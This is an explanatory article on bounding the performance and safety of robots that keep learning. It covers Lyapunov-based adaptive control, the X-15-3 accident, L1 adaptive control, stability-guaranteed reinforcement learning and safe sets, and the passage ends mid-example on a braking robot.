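# Performance-bounded lifelong learning in robots

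## Robots that keep learning, and what it means to bound them

Lifelong learning in robotics, also called continual learning, is learning that continues over a robot's working life, across changing tasks and conditions. A conventional factory robot repeats its program until someone replaces it. A robot with lifelong learning changes its behaviour as it meets new objects, new floors and wear in its own joints, so its designers cannot foresee in detail what it will do after a year. Performance-bounded lifelong learning is the attempt to limit in advance what such a robot can do, or how badly it can do its job, whatever it learns. The phrase describes an aim rather than one established method, and engineers pursue it with quite different tools, including calculations of which states are safe, devices that override the robot's choices, restrictions on how far learning may change it, statistical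 tests, and motors too weak to do much damage.

### Learning over a working life

Most robot learning research of the early 1990s taught a robot one isolated task. In *A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control*, Thrun (1994) objected that a robot that learns every task from scratch needs a great many examples, and that each one takes a long time to collect on slow hardware. He proposed treating the robot as a learner that faces many tasks over its lifetime. The tasks share a body and an environment, so what the robot learns about either during one task can help it learn the next one faster.

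Thrun tried part of this on Xavier, a mobile robot at Carnegie Mellon University with 24 sonar sensors, a laser range finder and a camera. Xavier had to drive to a marked target in a laboratory, and every three seconds it chose one of seven actions, from sharp turns to straight motion. The experiment is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms.

A *policy* is the rule a robot uses to choose an action from what it senses. Xavier's policy took in 46 numbers from the sensors and returned one of the seven movements. A *reward* is a number that scores an outcome. Xavier got +100 for halting in front of the marker and −100 for losing sight of it. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. Xavier drove, reached the marker or lost it, and afterwards favoured the turns that had led to success.

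The particular method was Q-learning, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. The value stands for the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which Thrun set to 0.9. An action that leads to the target three steps later is therefore worth about 0.9³ × 100, or 73. After each run the program re-estimated the values from all the runs so far, and the policy was to take the action with the highest Q. The procedure sets no limit on the policy that the rewards produce.

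Xavier also had a *dynamics model*, a description of how the robot's state changes in response to its actions and to disturbances. From the current sensor readings and an action, such as a left turn, the model predicted the next readings. Thrun called these action models and built them as neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) that are set by training on examples. The models helped modestly when the target stayed in one place, where Xavier learned the task in fewer than 19 runs with them and fewer than 24 without them. But when Thrun moved the target after training or blocked the path with unfamiliar obstacles, Xavier consistently failed without the models and succeeded more than 90% of the time with them.

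Thrun's headline figure of under ten minutes of learning leaves out the time spent collecting some 3,000 training examples for the models. He trained the models first and froze them while the policy learned. He also conceded that he had not yet studied several tasks in practice, so the paper that set out lifelong robot learning demonstrated only one part of it. It matters more for the subject of bounds that Xavier's protection against collisions did not depend on what the robot had learned. A hand-written routine detected obstacles, slowed the robot and turned it aside if necessary, whatever action the policy had commanded.

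Sharing knowledge between tasks has a drawback that grows with the number of tasks. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier learned behaviour when a network trains on something new. For example, an arm that learns to pack bottles may lose its skill at packing boxes, because both skills depend on the same weights. Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI for robotics?*, list this among the field's open questions. They ask how anyone can be sure that a robot that learns something new can still do the important thing it could do yesterday, and how to test a machine when nobody knows in advance what situations it will meet or what it will learn from them. A robot's body may also change. After five or eight years of work it may have a different gripper or motor, and its learned skills may not transfer.

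### Frozen, updated, or learning at work

Deployed robots differ in when and where they learn. In the simplest arrangement, the manufacturer trains a policy and freezes it before delivery. In another, robots in service send their experience to a central system, which trains a new version of the policy and sends it to the fleet. In the most open-ended arrangement, the robot itself learns while it works.

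Systems built with reinforcement learning are still usually frozen after training. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix" and object to it. Simulations get friction, mass and sensor delays slightly wrong, so a frozen policy starts out mismatched to its robot, and the mismatch grows as the joints wear. *Position* gives four reasons why a deployed system's world keeps changing: the system's own actions alter it, outside conditions and hardware change, people revise the goals, and situations arise that no finite training covered. It concludes that a system that still receives a reward signal after deployment should never stop learning. Its account of what goes wrong with frozen robots is persuasive, but it offers little evidence that continued learning works on robots, since its two successful cases of learning after deployment are a code-completion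 tool and the matching of drivers to passengers at the ride-hailing company Lyft.

A frozen policy can still respond to events. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, separates execution from the training of the model. If someone moves a cup, new camera images change the robot's estimate of where the cup is, and so its next movement, while every parameter stays the same. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of large pre-trained models for robots, similarly separates real-time adjustment from continuous learning, which it places in slower outer loops. Gao and colleagues note that a robot can also store records or skills for later use without changing its parameters. A robot with fixed parameters may therefore act differently as its memory grows, and an engineer who checks only the parameters will miss the change.

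Self-driving cars are the clearest commercial example of the fleet arrangement. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle of continuous improvement built on the driving software and a realistic simulator. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the driver as "constantly learning", but before the company deploys a safety-relevant software update, it repeats the analysis it used to judge the first version ready, now with twelve acceptance criteria. Gao and colleagues generalize this separation between learning and deployment. They require new weights to be validated before release, and releasing the weights does not yet activate them on any robot.

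Research groups have been shortening the cycle. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots from the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. While the robots worked, a central learner trained one shared policy on their successes, failures and occasional human corrections, and the system periodically sent them the new version. The average success rate reached 95%. The procedure typically took only a few hours of robot time, far too short to show what years of updates would do.

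*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system in which up to 96 robots share a policy. After an initial phase of human teaching, people no longer demonstrate or correct movements, but they still label each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end and searches all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments. It then trains the shared policy more heavily on the actions recorded at those moments. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Because the robots work and pause at different times, they may run different versions of the policy during learning. A guarantee about the fleet's policy therefore has to cover every version in use.

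Robots that learn where they work exist mostly in pilots and company announcements. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) covers a pilot line at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer, where AgiBot says its robots learn new skills within tens of minutes and then complete every task over long periods. According to Ubergizmo (2025), the robot retrains only when the product or the surroundings change, so it learns in bursts and its skills stay fixed in between. Walden Robotics, which spun out of the Toyota Research Institute in January 2026, makes a stronger claim. Its co-founder Adrien Gaidon said at an event held by the cloud company CoreWeave that the firm's factory machines "continuously learn from deployment" (Stevens, *Data centers to factory floors*, 2026). Robots that also improve their own software are still in development. TechRadar's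 *'The beginning of The Matrix'* (2026) describes one such project at the humanoid maker Unitree.

Robots today commonly run either a frozen policy or one whose updates are reviewed. Billard and colleagues describe, as one of the long-term challenges, learning modules that run around the clock on the robot, in parallel with a control module that carries out only policies somebody has already validated. Even this design separates what the robot is learning from what it is allowed to do.

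### DARPA's request for limits

*Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, is the clearest early statement of the wish to bound such machines. It announced a four-year programme called Lifelong Learning Machines, or L2M. The programme's manager, Hava Siegelmann, complained that preparing a learning system for a new kind of situation meant taking it out of service and retraining it. The programme sought systems that would learn from new situations while staying inside "a predetermined set of limits that the system cannot override", such as driverless cars that become safer with experience.

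Besides limits that the system cannot override, DARPA's announcement asked for techniques for monitoring a learning system's behaviour, for "setting limits on the scope of its ability to adapt", and for intervening when needed. Limits on adaptation are easy to confuse with limits on behaviour. A limit on behaviour prevents certain results but leaves the learning unrestricted, as Xavier's obstacle routine did. A limit on adaptation restricts the learning itself, for instance by fixing how far the weights may move in one update. An engineer can impose either without the other. A car whose software may change only a little can still run a red light after a small change, and a car that physically cannot exceed walking pace can have no limit on what it learns about steering.

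The programme is complete. Its page, DARPA's *L2M*, repeats that the systems should be "subject to safety limits" and should keep earlier learning, but does not specify which quantities the limits should cover, how tight they should be or under what conditions they should hold. The programme's measured results cover how well learners did their tasks. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) offers a suite of metrics for lifelong learners and applies it in five case studies. These metrics record how a learner has performed, but bounding its performance also requires an argument that it will not do worse.

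### The five parts of a bound

A bound is a claim that a stated quantity will stay within a limit, under stated assumptions, whatever the robot learns. To check the claim, one needs to know five things: the quantity, the limit, the assumptions, the period the claim covers, and its strength, meaning whether it holds always, with a stated probability, or on average. Everyday promises about robots usually leave some of these out.

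| | "This arm will never exceed 0.25 m/s" | "This robot will deliver 95% of parcels" |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Speed, but of which point? The tip of the tool moves faster than the elbow | Share of parcels delivered, once someone has defined "delivered" |
| Limit | At most 0.25 m/s | At least 95% |
| Assumptions | Speed sensors and brakes work; nobody shoves the arm | Parcels, routes and weather resemble those of the tests |
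| Period | "Never" includes the time when the arm is learning | Unstated: from the first day, or only after training? |
| Strength | Always | Unclear: an average, or a probability for each day? |

The period a performance bound covers matters more for a learning robot than for other machines, because a robot that learns by trial and error makes mistakes while it learns. A courier robot might deliver 95% of its parcels once it knows the district, but far fewer in its first week. A bound on the finished policy does little to protect that week's customers. A robot that keeps learning may never have a finished policy, in which case a bound that applies only after training would never take effect.

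The parcel sentence is most ambiguous about how strong a promise it makes. Suppose the robot delivers its full load on 90 days out of 100 and half its load on the other ten. Its average is exactly 95%, so it keeps the promise if the promise is about the average. It breaks the promise if the promise is to reach 95% on at least 99 days in 100, because it does so on only 90. An average is often enough for a business that can make up for bad days, but it is a poor way to limit injuries, because good days don't undo them.

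A performance bound depends most on its assumptions, which are also the easiest part to leave unstated. *A PAC-Bayesian bound for Lifelong Learning* (2013) is a good example of a paper that states them. It relates the expected loss on a future task (the average error to expect there) to the average loss on the tasks already seen. No theorem can do this for arbitrary future tasks, so the bound requires an assumption, stated in the introduction, that the observed tasks are related to future ones. If a parcel robot trained in a flat suburb moves to a town of staircases, the evidence from the suburb is no longer a reliable guide to its performance. Engineers call this difference between the conditions where they gathered the evidence and those where the robot works a *distribution shift*.

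Judged against these five parts, even a good test result falls short of a bound. The 98.3% success rate on phone packaging in *Learning from Fleet Experience* comes from 120 trials (118 successes) on two robots that had not been used to collect the data. The testing was careful, but it measured the policy at only one moment. The next update could raise or lower the rate, and the test doesn't show which.

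### Safety bounds and performance bounds

The arm and the courier also illustrate different kinds of guarantee. A *safety bound* limits harm or entry into forbidden states, such as a speed above 0.25 m/s near a person. A *performance bound* limits how badly the robot can do its task, for example through a minimum success rate or a maximum path-following error. A robot can meet one kind of bound without meeting the other. A robot that never moves meets the speed bound but delivers no parcels, while a courier that knocks over a pedestrian every week may still deliver 95% of its load.

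A useful robot needs both promises, since neither implies the other, but they conflict. A slower arm is less dangerous but gets less done. Gao and colleagues likewise assess safety separately from robustness. They define safety as keeping risks within stated limits during learning and operation, and robustness as the ability to maintain task performance under disturbances and changes. They also warn that a robot that calls for human help less often may be cheaper to run, but withholding help it needs can undermine both safety and the task.

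Engineers also have to enforce the two kinds of bound differently. A motor controller can keep an arm below 0.25 m/s by blocking faster commands, whatever policy issues them. Blocking commands cannot ensure that a robot delivers a parcel. That requires a policy good enough for the job, either the one that is still learning or an older one that the robot can fall back on, and a performance bound can be no more reliable than the evidence about that policy.

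## Predicting the outcome without predicting the learning process

Engineers who want to bound a learning robot's performance cannot predict what it will learn, so they look for a quantity that learning cannot increase. The same reasoning applies to a double pendulum, which is a weighted rod hanging from the end of another weighted rod. It swings so erratically that nobody can predict its position a minute after its release. But if it starts from rest, its centre of mass will never rise above the starting height, because rising higher would take extra energy and friction only removes energy.

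### The argument, premise by premise

Let V be a number that depends on the condition of the robot and of its learning program. The argument has three premises:

1. No step that the learner may take increases V.
2. V starts at or below some level c.
3. As long as V is at or below c, the outcome stays within its limit.

No learning step increases V, so if V starts at or below c, it stays there. That is, Vₙ₊₁ ≤ Vₙ for every step n, so Vₙ ≤ V₀ ≤ c. This limit does not depend on the order of the steps, so it holds for both of two initially identical robots even if they go to different kitchens, learn from different mistakes and end up with quite different parameters.

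An engineer has to check every step that the learning rule permits, including the steps it would take on misleading data. V must also not grow when a gust or a shove disturbs the robot. These checks require some knowledge of the robot's dynamics, but usually far less than forecasting its learning would. Alternatively, the engineer can forbid the steps that would increase V, which is one reason for restricting a learner's updates. Either way, the states in which V is at most c form a safe set, where the robot can stay indefinitely, provided that none of them is a forbidden state.

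### Lyapunov's direct method

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov gave this reasoning its general form in 1892. He wanted to know whether a moving system stays near an equilibrium, or returns to it, after a small disturbance. His method is called "direct" because it doesn't require solving the equations of motion.

The method needs a function V of the system's state that equals zero at the equilibrium and is positive everywhere else. V' is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. If V' is never positive, V cannot rise above its starting value, so a small disturbance has a small effect. Control theorists call this *stability*. In *Stability-Guaranteed Reinforcement Learning for Contact-rich Manipulation*, Khader, Yin and colleagues (2020) want a robot to meet stricter conditions: V grows without limit as the state moves away from the equilibrium, and V' is negative everywhere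 except at the equilibrium. The system then also returns to the equilibrium, a property called *asymptotic stability*.

For example, suppose a quantity x changes at the rate x' = −x³, and let V = x²/2. By the chain rule, V' = x·x' = −x⁴, which is negative unless x is zero. We can therefore conclude, without calculating x at any particular time, that x never moves further from zero than it was at the start and that it approaches zero over time.

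There is no general method for finding V. In a mechanical system, V is often the energy. In a learning system, V must also account for the changing parameters.

### A controller that learns one number

Adaptive control was the first branch of engineering to predict the outcome of learning without predicting the learning process. Hovakimyan, a control theorist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, traces its history to the autopilots of the early 1950s. Aircraft had begun to fly over such a wide range of heights and speeds that no fixed controller setting worked for all of them, so engineers devised several schemes that let a controller adjust its own settings.

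The simplest modern version has one state and one learned number. Let x be the speed of a motor relative to some resting value, and suppose that it obeys

x' = ax + u

Here u is the controller's command and a is a constant that the designer doesn't know. If a is 3, the motor is badly unstable: without control, any deviation grows about twentyfold every second. The designer wants the motor to behave like a well-mannered reference model,

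xm' = −xm + r

where r is the instruction from the operator. The controller applies u = −kx + r. If the designer knew a, setting the gain k to a + 1 would make the motor copy the reference exactly, so for a = 3 the ideal gain is 4. Since a is unknown, the controller adjusts k as it runs:

k' = g·e·x

The error e = x − xm measures how far the motor departs from the reference, and g sets the speed of learning.

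Now write K for k − (a + 1), the distance between the current gain and the ideal one. Subtracting the reference equation from the motor's equation gives

e' = (a − k)x + xm = −e − Kx

Take the following V, which adds the error of the motor to the error of the learner:

V = e²/2 + K²/(2g)

Because a is constant, K changes at the same rate as k, and so

V' = e·e' + K·k'/g = −e² − eKx + eKx = −e²

The two awkward terms cancel, because whoever designed the learning rule chose it to make them cancel. V can therefore never grow, whatever the operator instructs. Since e²/2 is only one part of V, it follows that

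|e| ≤ √(e(0)² + K(0)²/g)

Suppose that a = 3, k starts at 0, the error starts at 0 and g = 100. K then starts at −4, so the error can never exceed √(16/100), or 0.4. This limit stays the same whether the operator commands steps, sine waves or random jumps, though the controller will learn something different from each. K²/(2g) also cannot exceed the starting value of V, so the gain k always stays between 0 and 8.

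The designer cannot compute V while the motor runs, because K depends on the unknown a, but the proof requires only a range for a. If a is between −5 and 3, then K(0) is between −4 and 4, and the limit of 0.4 holds for every motor in that range.

Suppose the operator gives no instruction, so r and xm are zero, and somebody pushes the motor to a starting value x(0). The equations become x' = (3 − k)x and k' = 100x², which together keep x² + (k − 3)²/100 constant. This constant determines the exact final value of the gain k, which is what the controller learns.

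| Starting push x(0) | Largest error | Guaranteed limit | Final gain k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 6.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 8.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 13.4 |

After a push of 0.4, for instance, the motor speeds up to 0.5 while the gain climbs to 3, and then slows to a halt. By then the gain has passed the ideal value of 4 and reached 8, where it stays because there is no error left to correct it. If the motor is never pushed, the gain stays at 0, which could not hold an unstable motor steady without further adaptation. Under a steady instruction of 1, the error stays at zero only if the gain is exactly 4. The final gain depends on what happened to the motor, but in all of these cases the error stays within the limit that the designer could have calculated beforehand.

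With an extra step, the proof also shows that the error shrinks to zero if the instructions stay within some range. The step is needed because V' is zero whenever e is zero, even if K is not. It usually relies on Barbalat's lemma, which Lavretsky (2024) teaches alongside Lyapunov's method in *Adaptive Control*. V falls at the rate e² and cannot fall below zero, so the total of e² over all time is finite, at most 0.08 in the example with a limit of 0.4. An error must shrink to zero if it cannot change arbitrarily fast and the total of its square is finite.

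### Delays, disturbances and Rohrs's counterexamples

Raising g from 100 to 10,000 cuts the limit on the error from 0.4 to 0.04. In theory, a still larger g could make the limit as small as desired, but learning faster has a drawback in a real motor.

With a steady instruction of 1, the error and the gain oscillate together like a weight on a spring, at a frequency of √g radians per second. That is about 1.6 swings a second for g = 100 and 16 for g = 10,000. In the ideal equations the swings always die away. But if the command reaches the motor after a short delay, the terms that cancelled in V' come from different moments, so they no longer cancel and V can grow. Small swings around the steady state then die away only if the delay is shorter than about 1/g seconds. This limit is almost 10 milliseconds for g = 100, but only a tenth of a millisecond for g = 10,000, the controller with the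 tenfold tighter error limit.

A small steady disturbance does damage more slowly. If a constant push d is added to the motor, V' becomes −e² + e·d, which is positive whenever the error is smaller than the push and has the same sign. With g = 100 again, no instruction and a push of 0.1, the gain rises at the rate 100x², so it can never fall, while the motor's deviation settles near 0.1/(k − 3). The gain k therefore grows roughly as 3 + ∛(3t), with t in seconds, reaching about 25 after an hour and 460 after a year.

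In the ideal equations, the drift in the gain is harmless and the error keeps shrinking. But with a delay of 5 milliseconds, the motor becomes unstable once the gain passes about 310, which happens after nearly four months. The deviation then grows, and the learning rule responds by raising the gain further. A tester who watched the machine for its first three months would have recorded steady improvement. This kind of failure is worrying in a robot that learns over its working life, because it can follow a long period of good performance without warning.

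Charles Rohrs and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the problem famous in the early 1980s. They took adaptive controllers that had stability proofs and simulated them controlling a machine slightly more complicated than the proofs assumed. Besides the slow behaviour that the designer had modelled, the machine had fast, heavily damped behaviour of the kind that engineers normally ignore. When the instructions contained a sine wave of a particular high frequency, the gains drifted until the system became unstable. The same thing happened with a constant instruction and a small oscillating disturbance. The proofs were correct, but the simulated machine violated their assumption about its dynamics, so V could grow.

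Control engineers have since developed several repairs. A controller can stop learning while the error is small enough to be noise, pull its parameters gently back towards their starting values, or keep them within a fixed range. Each repair usually reduces accuracy, because the error may no longer shrink to zero, but it lets the controller withstand disturbances up to a stated size.

### The loss of X-15-3

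Adaptive control had already contributed to a death in the X-15 program. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew nearly 200 times between 1959 and 1968. Of the three built, only X-15-3 had an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain how it worked in their 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. The MH-96 measured oscillation in its own control signal at around half a cycle per second, the frequency at which instability tended to appear. It lowered its gain when the oscillation exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise, which kept the gain close to the highest value the aircraft could tolerate. Pilots generally rated X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

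This rule has no stability proof based on a V. According to Dydek and colleagues, formal methods for proving adaptive controllers stable date from 1970 onwards. The MH-96 was designed before then, so its designers had only the record of past flights to show that the gain would come down in time.

On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the X-15's controls during the climb. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the disturbance to an experiment on board. The aircraft's heading began to drift, and at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet its nose was 15 degrees off course. It continued to turn as it descended and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the MH-96 adaptive control system then went into a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself, and prevented further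 recovery. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the first and only aerospace accident to kill crew aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

Dydek and colleagues rebuilt the flight in a simulation. They modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right wing's control surface, and the simulated aircraft drifted, departed from its course and spun much as the real one had. When they replaced the MH-96 with a controller designed by Lyapunov's method, the simulated aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre.

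Part of the improvement came from how the new controller handles the actuators, the hydraulic devices that move the control surfaces. Once a surface has reached its stop, a stronger command has no effect. An adaptive controller that doesn't account for this may treat the remaining error as a fault in its settings and keep adjusting them uselessly. The new controller calculates how much of the error comes from the stops, subtracts it and learns only from the rest. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) develops the design further.

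The 2008 paper concludes from the simulation that all 200 flights would have ended safely with a modern controller. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, partly because the simulation did not reproduce parts of the accident, including Adams's recovery from the spin and a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre that he overdid. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also attribute much of the accident to the design of the displays, which affected the pilot's decisions, and to instrument failures, which a better controller would not have repaired. The simulation does make it plausible that a controller with a stability proof could have coped with a sudden loss of control authority of the kind the researchers assumed.

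Engineers had known about the limit cycle, but according to NASA (2015) they considered it benign within its own subsystem. It became dangerous when combined with other failures. A proof about a robot's controller has the same weakness if it assumes that the sensors, the power supply and the person in charge all work normally.

### L1 adaptive control

The delay calculation above shows that faster learning tightens the limit on the error but makes the machine less tolerant of delays. L1 adaptive control, whose first papers appeared in 2006, is designed to keep fast learning from reducing that tolerance. *Safe Learning and Control with L1-Adaptation* (Hovakimyan, 2021) describes its parts. A predictor runs alongside the machine and calculates how the machine should be moving. An adaptation law compares this prediction with the measured motion and quickly estimates any force missing from the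 model. A low-pass filter then removes fast changes from the controller's correction before it reaches the motors.

The estimate can therefore change rapidly while the motors receive only corrections that they have time to carry out. In the simple controller, g set both the accuracy and the tolerance of delay, but in the L1 design the filter sets the tolerance, so the designer can make the estimation fast without losing that tolerance. Hovakimyan claims that the method limits the error from the first moment of operation and has a known margin for delay.

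The controller can't correct a disturbance that changes too fast to pass through the filter. Once the designer has fixed the margin for delay, they can tighten the limit on the error only to a certain point.

Engineers have tested the method on full-size aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base, using an F-16 and a Learjet whose handling they could deliberately alter. Hovakimyan reports that the controller restored safe and consistent handling on the Learjet when the aircraft's behaviour departed from normal. Most adaptive methods have less evidence behind them, but this account comes from the method's leading developer. Good handling in tests is also weaker evidence than directly checking that the error stayed within its calculated limit.

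Gahlawat, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2020), in *Contraction L1-Adaptive Control using Gaussian Processes*, add machine learning. They assume that a robot's state x obeys

x' = f(x) + B(x)(u + h)

The functions f and B are the known part of the dynamics, u is the command, and h is everything the model leaves out, such as drag or wind. While the robot works, a Gaussian process learns h from measurements. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that returns a best estimate and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.

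The bound is a tube around the planned path. With high probability, the robot always stays within a radius ρ of its planned position, and the engineer can calculate ρ before the robot moves. At the start, when the robot has learned nothing, the tube is wide and the planner has to keep well clear of obstacles. As the estimate of h improves, the tube narrows and the planner can choose faster routes. If the robot learns badly, the tube stays wide. Gahlawat and colleagues say that safety is then "decoupled from learning", which is close to DARPA's request for limits that a learning system could not override.

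The tube still depends on the engineer's assumptions. The unmodelled part h must stay below a known size, vary smoothly, and resemble the functions that the chosen Gaussian process would generate. It must also act through the same channels as the motors, so that some command could in principle cancel it. For example, a car's engine can make up for a headwind but not for a gust from the side. The worked examples use planar quadrotors, idealized drones that move only in a vertical plane, so they don't test these assumptions on a real machine.

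### Trial and error with stable policies

The controllers described so far learn by correcting a measured error. Reinforcement learning is less orderly because the robot tries new policies partly at random, and a random policy could well make its arm move violently. Khader, Yin and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to keep the randomness and still guarantee that every trial is stable, a property they call *all-the-time-stability*.

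Their policy makes the arm behave as if springs and dampers connected its hand to the goal. Learning adjusts the stiffness, the damping and the positions of the springs. V is the energy stored in the springs plus the energy of the hand's motion, and this total cannot increase because the dampers steadily drain it. The proof requires the matrices that describe the springs and dampers to be positive definite, which means roughly that every spring pulls towards its own centre and every damper resists motion.

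The robot explores by drawing these matrices at random from a Wishart distribution, which produces only positive definite matrices, so the robot never draws an unstable policy. It tries 15 policies, keeps the best three, shifts the distribution towards them and repeats. It draws the random numbers once per trial because adding noise to each movement would invalidate the proof.

Khader and colleagues had a real two-armed YuMi robot learn to push a peg 27 millimetres wide into a hole half a millimetre wider. After 20 rounds of learning, or about 300 trials, 11 of the 15 attempts in a round succeeded. In the fifth round, many attempts succeeded because the robot slid the peg along the surface until it reached the hole. Later it learned to aim directly for the opening, which was faster. The researchers had programmed neither strategy, and the robot behaved stably throughout. In simulation, they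 compared the method with a neural-network learner that had no stability guarantee. During its first ten rounds, that learner swept the simulated hand across large parts of the workspace, while the stable policies kept it within a much smaller region.

Springs limit what a robot can learn to do, so the group next built a neural network with the same property. Khader, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Deep Energy Shaping Policies for Stability-Guaranteed Manipulation*, use one network to learn the shape of an energy landscape and another to learn the damping. The architecture forces the landscape to be a bowl with its lowest point at the goal, whatever values the weights take. Let x be the position of the arm relative to the goal, x' its velocity and M its inertia. Then

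V = ½xᵀSx + Ψ(x) + ½x'ᵀMx'

V' = −x'ᵀDx'

S is a learned stiffness, Ψ is the learned part of the bowl and D is the learned damping, which the architecture keeps positive definite. V falls whenever the arm moves. If the arm stops in free space away from the goal, the slope of the bowl sets it moving again. The result holds for all parameter values, including random ones, so the learning algorithm needs no further restriction.

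A stable policy can still fail at its task, however. In the final tests on the real robot, the trained policy inserted the peg every time when the arm started close to its usual position. When the researchers varied the starting joint angles more widely, with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, it succeeded in only a third of the attempts. An arm can be stable while stuck with its peg pressed against the rim of the hole. Stability therefore provides only a limited safety bound and little information about performance.

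The guarantee also assumes that whatever the arm touches is passive, meaning it cannot supply energy. A table and a wooden block are passive. The 2021 paper lists people, other robots and powered mechanisms as exceptions, and describes the limitation as not very serious because most objects have no motors. It is serious for a robot in a home or hospital, because the bound does not cover the people it is supposed to protect. The policy also needs a single goal position, which rules out repetitive motion such as walking.

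A less obvious weakness of stable policy search is that the limit can change with every new policy, because each policy brings a new V with a new starting value. The motor controller had a single limit for the whole of learning because its V included the learner's own error K. For example, if a one-kilogram load on a spring starts 0.3 metres from the goal, a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre stores 4.5 joules, enough to move the load at up to 3 metres per second. A spring a hundred times stiffer stores 450 joules and could move it at 30 metres per second. Both policies satisfy the theorem. To guarantee that no trial will exceed a particular speed, the engineer must also cap the stiffness or the energy, or rely on motors too weak to reach that speed.

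### Objections that the path matters too

One objection to this approach is that people care about how a robot learns as well as the outcome. Some of what happens during learning cannot be undone. In *Robot Learning Ensuring Stability and Robustness to Irreversible Events*, Falco (2025) points out that researchers usually assume a robot can return to the start after each trial and repeat the task without limit. But a robot hand that drops the object it is learning to turn may be unable to pick it up and continue learning. Falco, who worked on the stable policies with Khader, treats such events as a separate problem from stability. In his experiment, a reflex controller intervened to keep the object from slipping, and the learner received a penalty for each intervention, so the reflexes became less necessary over time.

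A bound that holds during learning can rule out an irreversible event if the robot would have to exceed the bound for the event to happen. If a mobile robot can fall downstairs only by straying more than 0.5 metres from its path, a limit of 0.4 metres that holds from the start rules out the fall. The same limit would not protect a glass in the robot's gripper, because it bounds only position. The arm could follow its path perfectly and still drop the glass.

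A stronger objection is that a robot can do harm on the way to a good end state, and a guarantee that concerns only the end state does not prevent this. An asymptotically stable arm can sweep through the space where somebody is standing before it settles at its goal. Gahlawat and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work on safe learning and conclude that a guarantee must also cover the transient, the period before the system settles. The limit of 0.4 in the motor example covers the transient because it holds at every instant. However, it limits only the departure from the reference, so somebody still has to choose a reference that would be harmless even with an error of 0.4. Small harms can also add up under a limit that holds at each instant. A rehabilitation robot that presses slightly too hard, always within its limit, may injure a patient after a thousand repetitions. Preventing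 that requires a bound on the total, such as the bound of 0.08 on the motor's accumulated squared error.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different objection in 2004. He argued that people hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for what a machine does because they can know and control how it will behave. But nobody can predict what a learning machine will do once it has changed itself through experience. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fairly be blamed, and since the machine can't be blamed either, there is a gap in responsibility.

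A bound removes part of this gap because it makes one thing about the machine predictable. Suppose a manufacturer claims that an arm will stay below 0.25 metres per second whatever it learns, and the arm then hits somebody at twice that speed. Either the proof was wrong, the arm did not match the design, or one of the stated assumptions failed. In each case it makes sense to ask who was supposed to check. The bound does not help with harm within the limit, because it does not make the particular act that caused the harm any more predictable. For example, the arm might move slowly and still leave a pan of hot oil where a child can reach it, because that arrangement had saved time in the past.

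Whether such cases leave a real responsibility gap depends on how much Matthias's argument requires a person to foresee. A dog owner can't predict whom the dog will bite or when, but most people would still blame an owner who knew it might bite and let it run loose. If foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough for responsibility, then a manufacturer who releases a learning robot into a kitchen can also be responsible for harm from the hot oil. On that view, the manufacturer's list of what the bound leaves out is also evidence of what it could have foreseen.

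## The safety envelope: states from which the robot can still avoid harm

In a stability proof, the engineer starts with a quantity V that learning cannot increase and derives the safe set from it. Much of the work on safe robot learning starts with the harmful states instead. The engineer lists them, such as contact with a wall, and then calculates from which other states the robot can still avoid them. Those other states form the safe set, which is a precise version of what engineers loosely call a machine's *safety envelope*.

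### A braking robot

The *constraint set* contains every state that is not a failure. A *safe set* is usually smaller. From any state in it, the robot can act to stay in the set, and so avoid failure, indefinitely. Fisac, a control researcher, and his colleagues use the name only for the largest such set, because it leaves the robot the most freedom. A smaller set can be too restrictive to be useful, such as one that keeps the robot in its charging dock.

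Suppose that a robot drives straight at a wall at speed v, and that its motors can slow it by at most 2 m/s². Stopping takes v/2 seconds and v²/4 metres. The robot is therefore in the safe set if its distance d from the wall satisfies

v²/4 ≤ d

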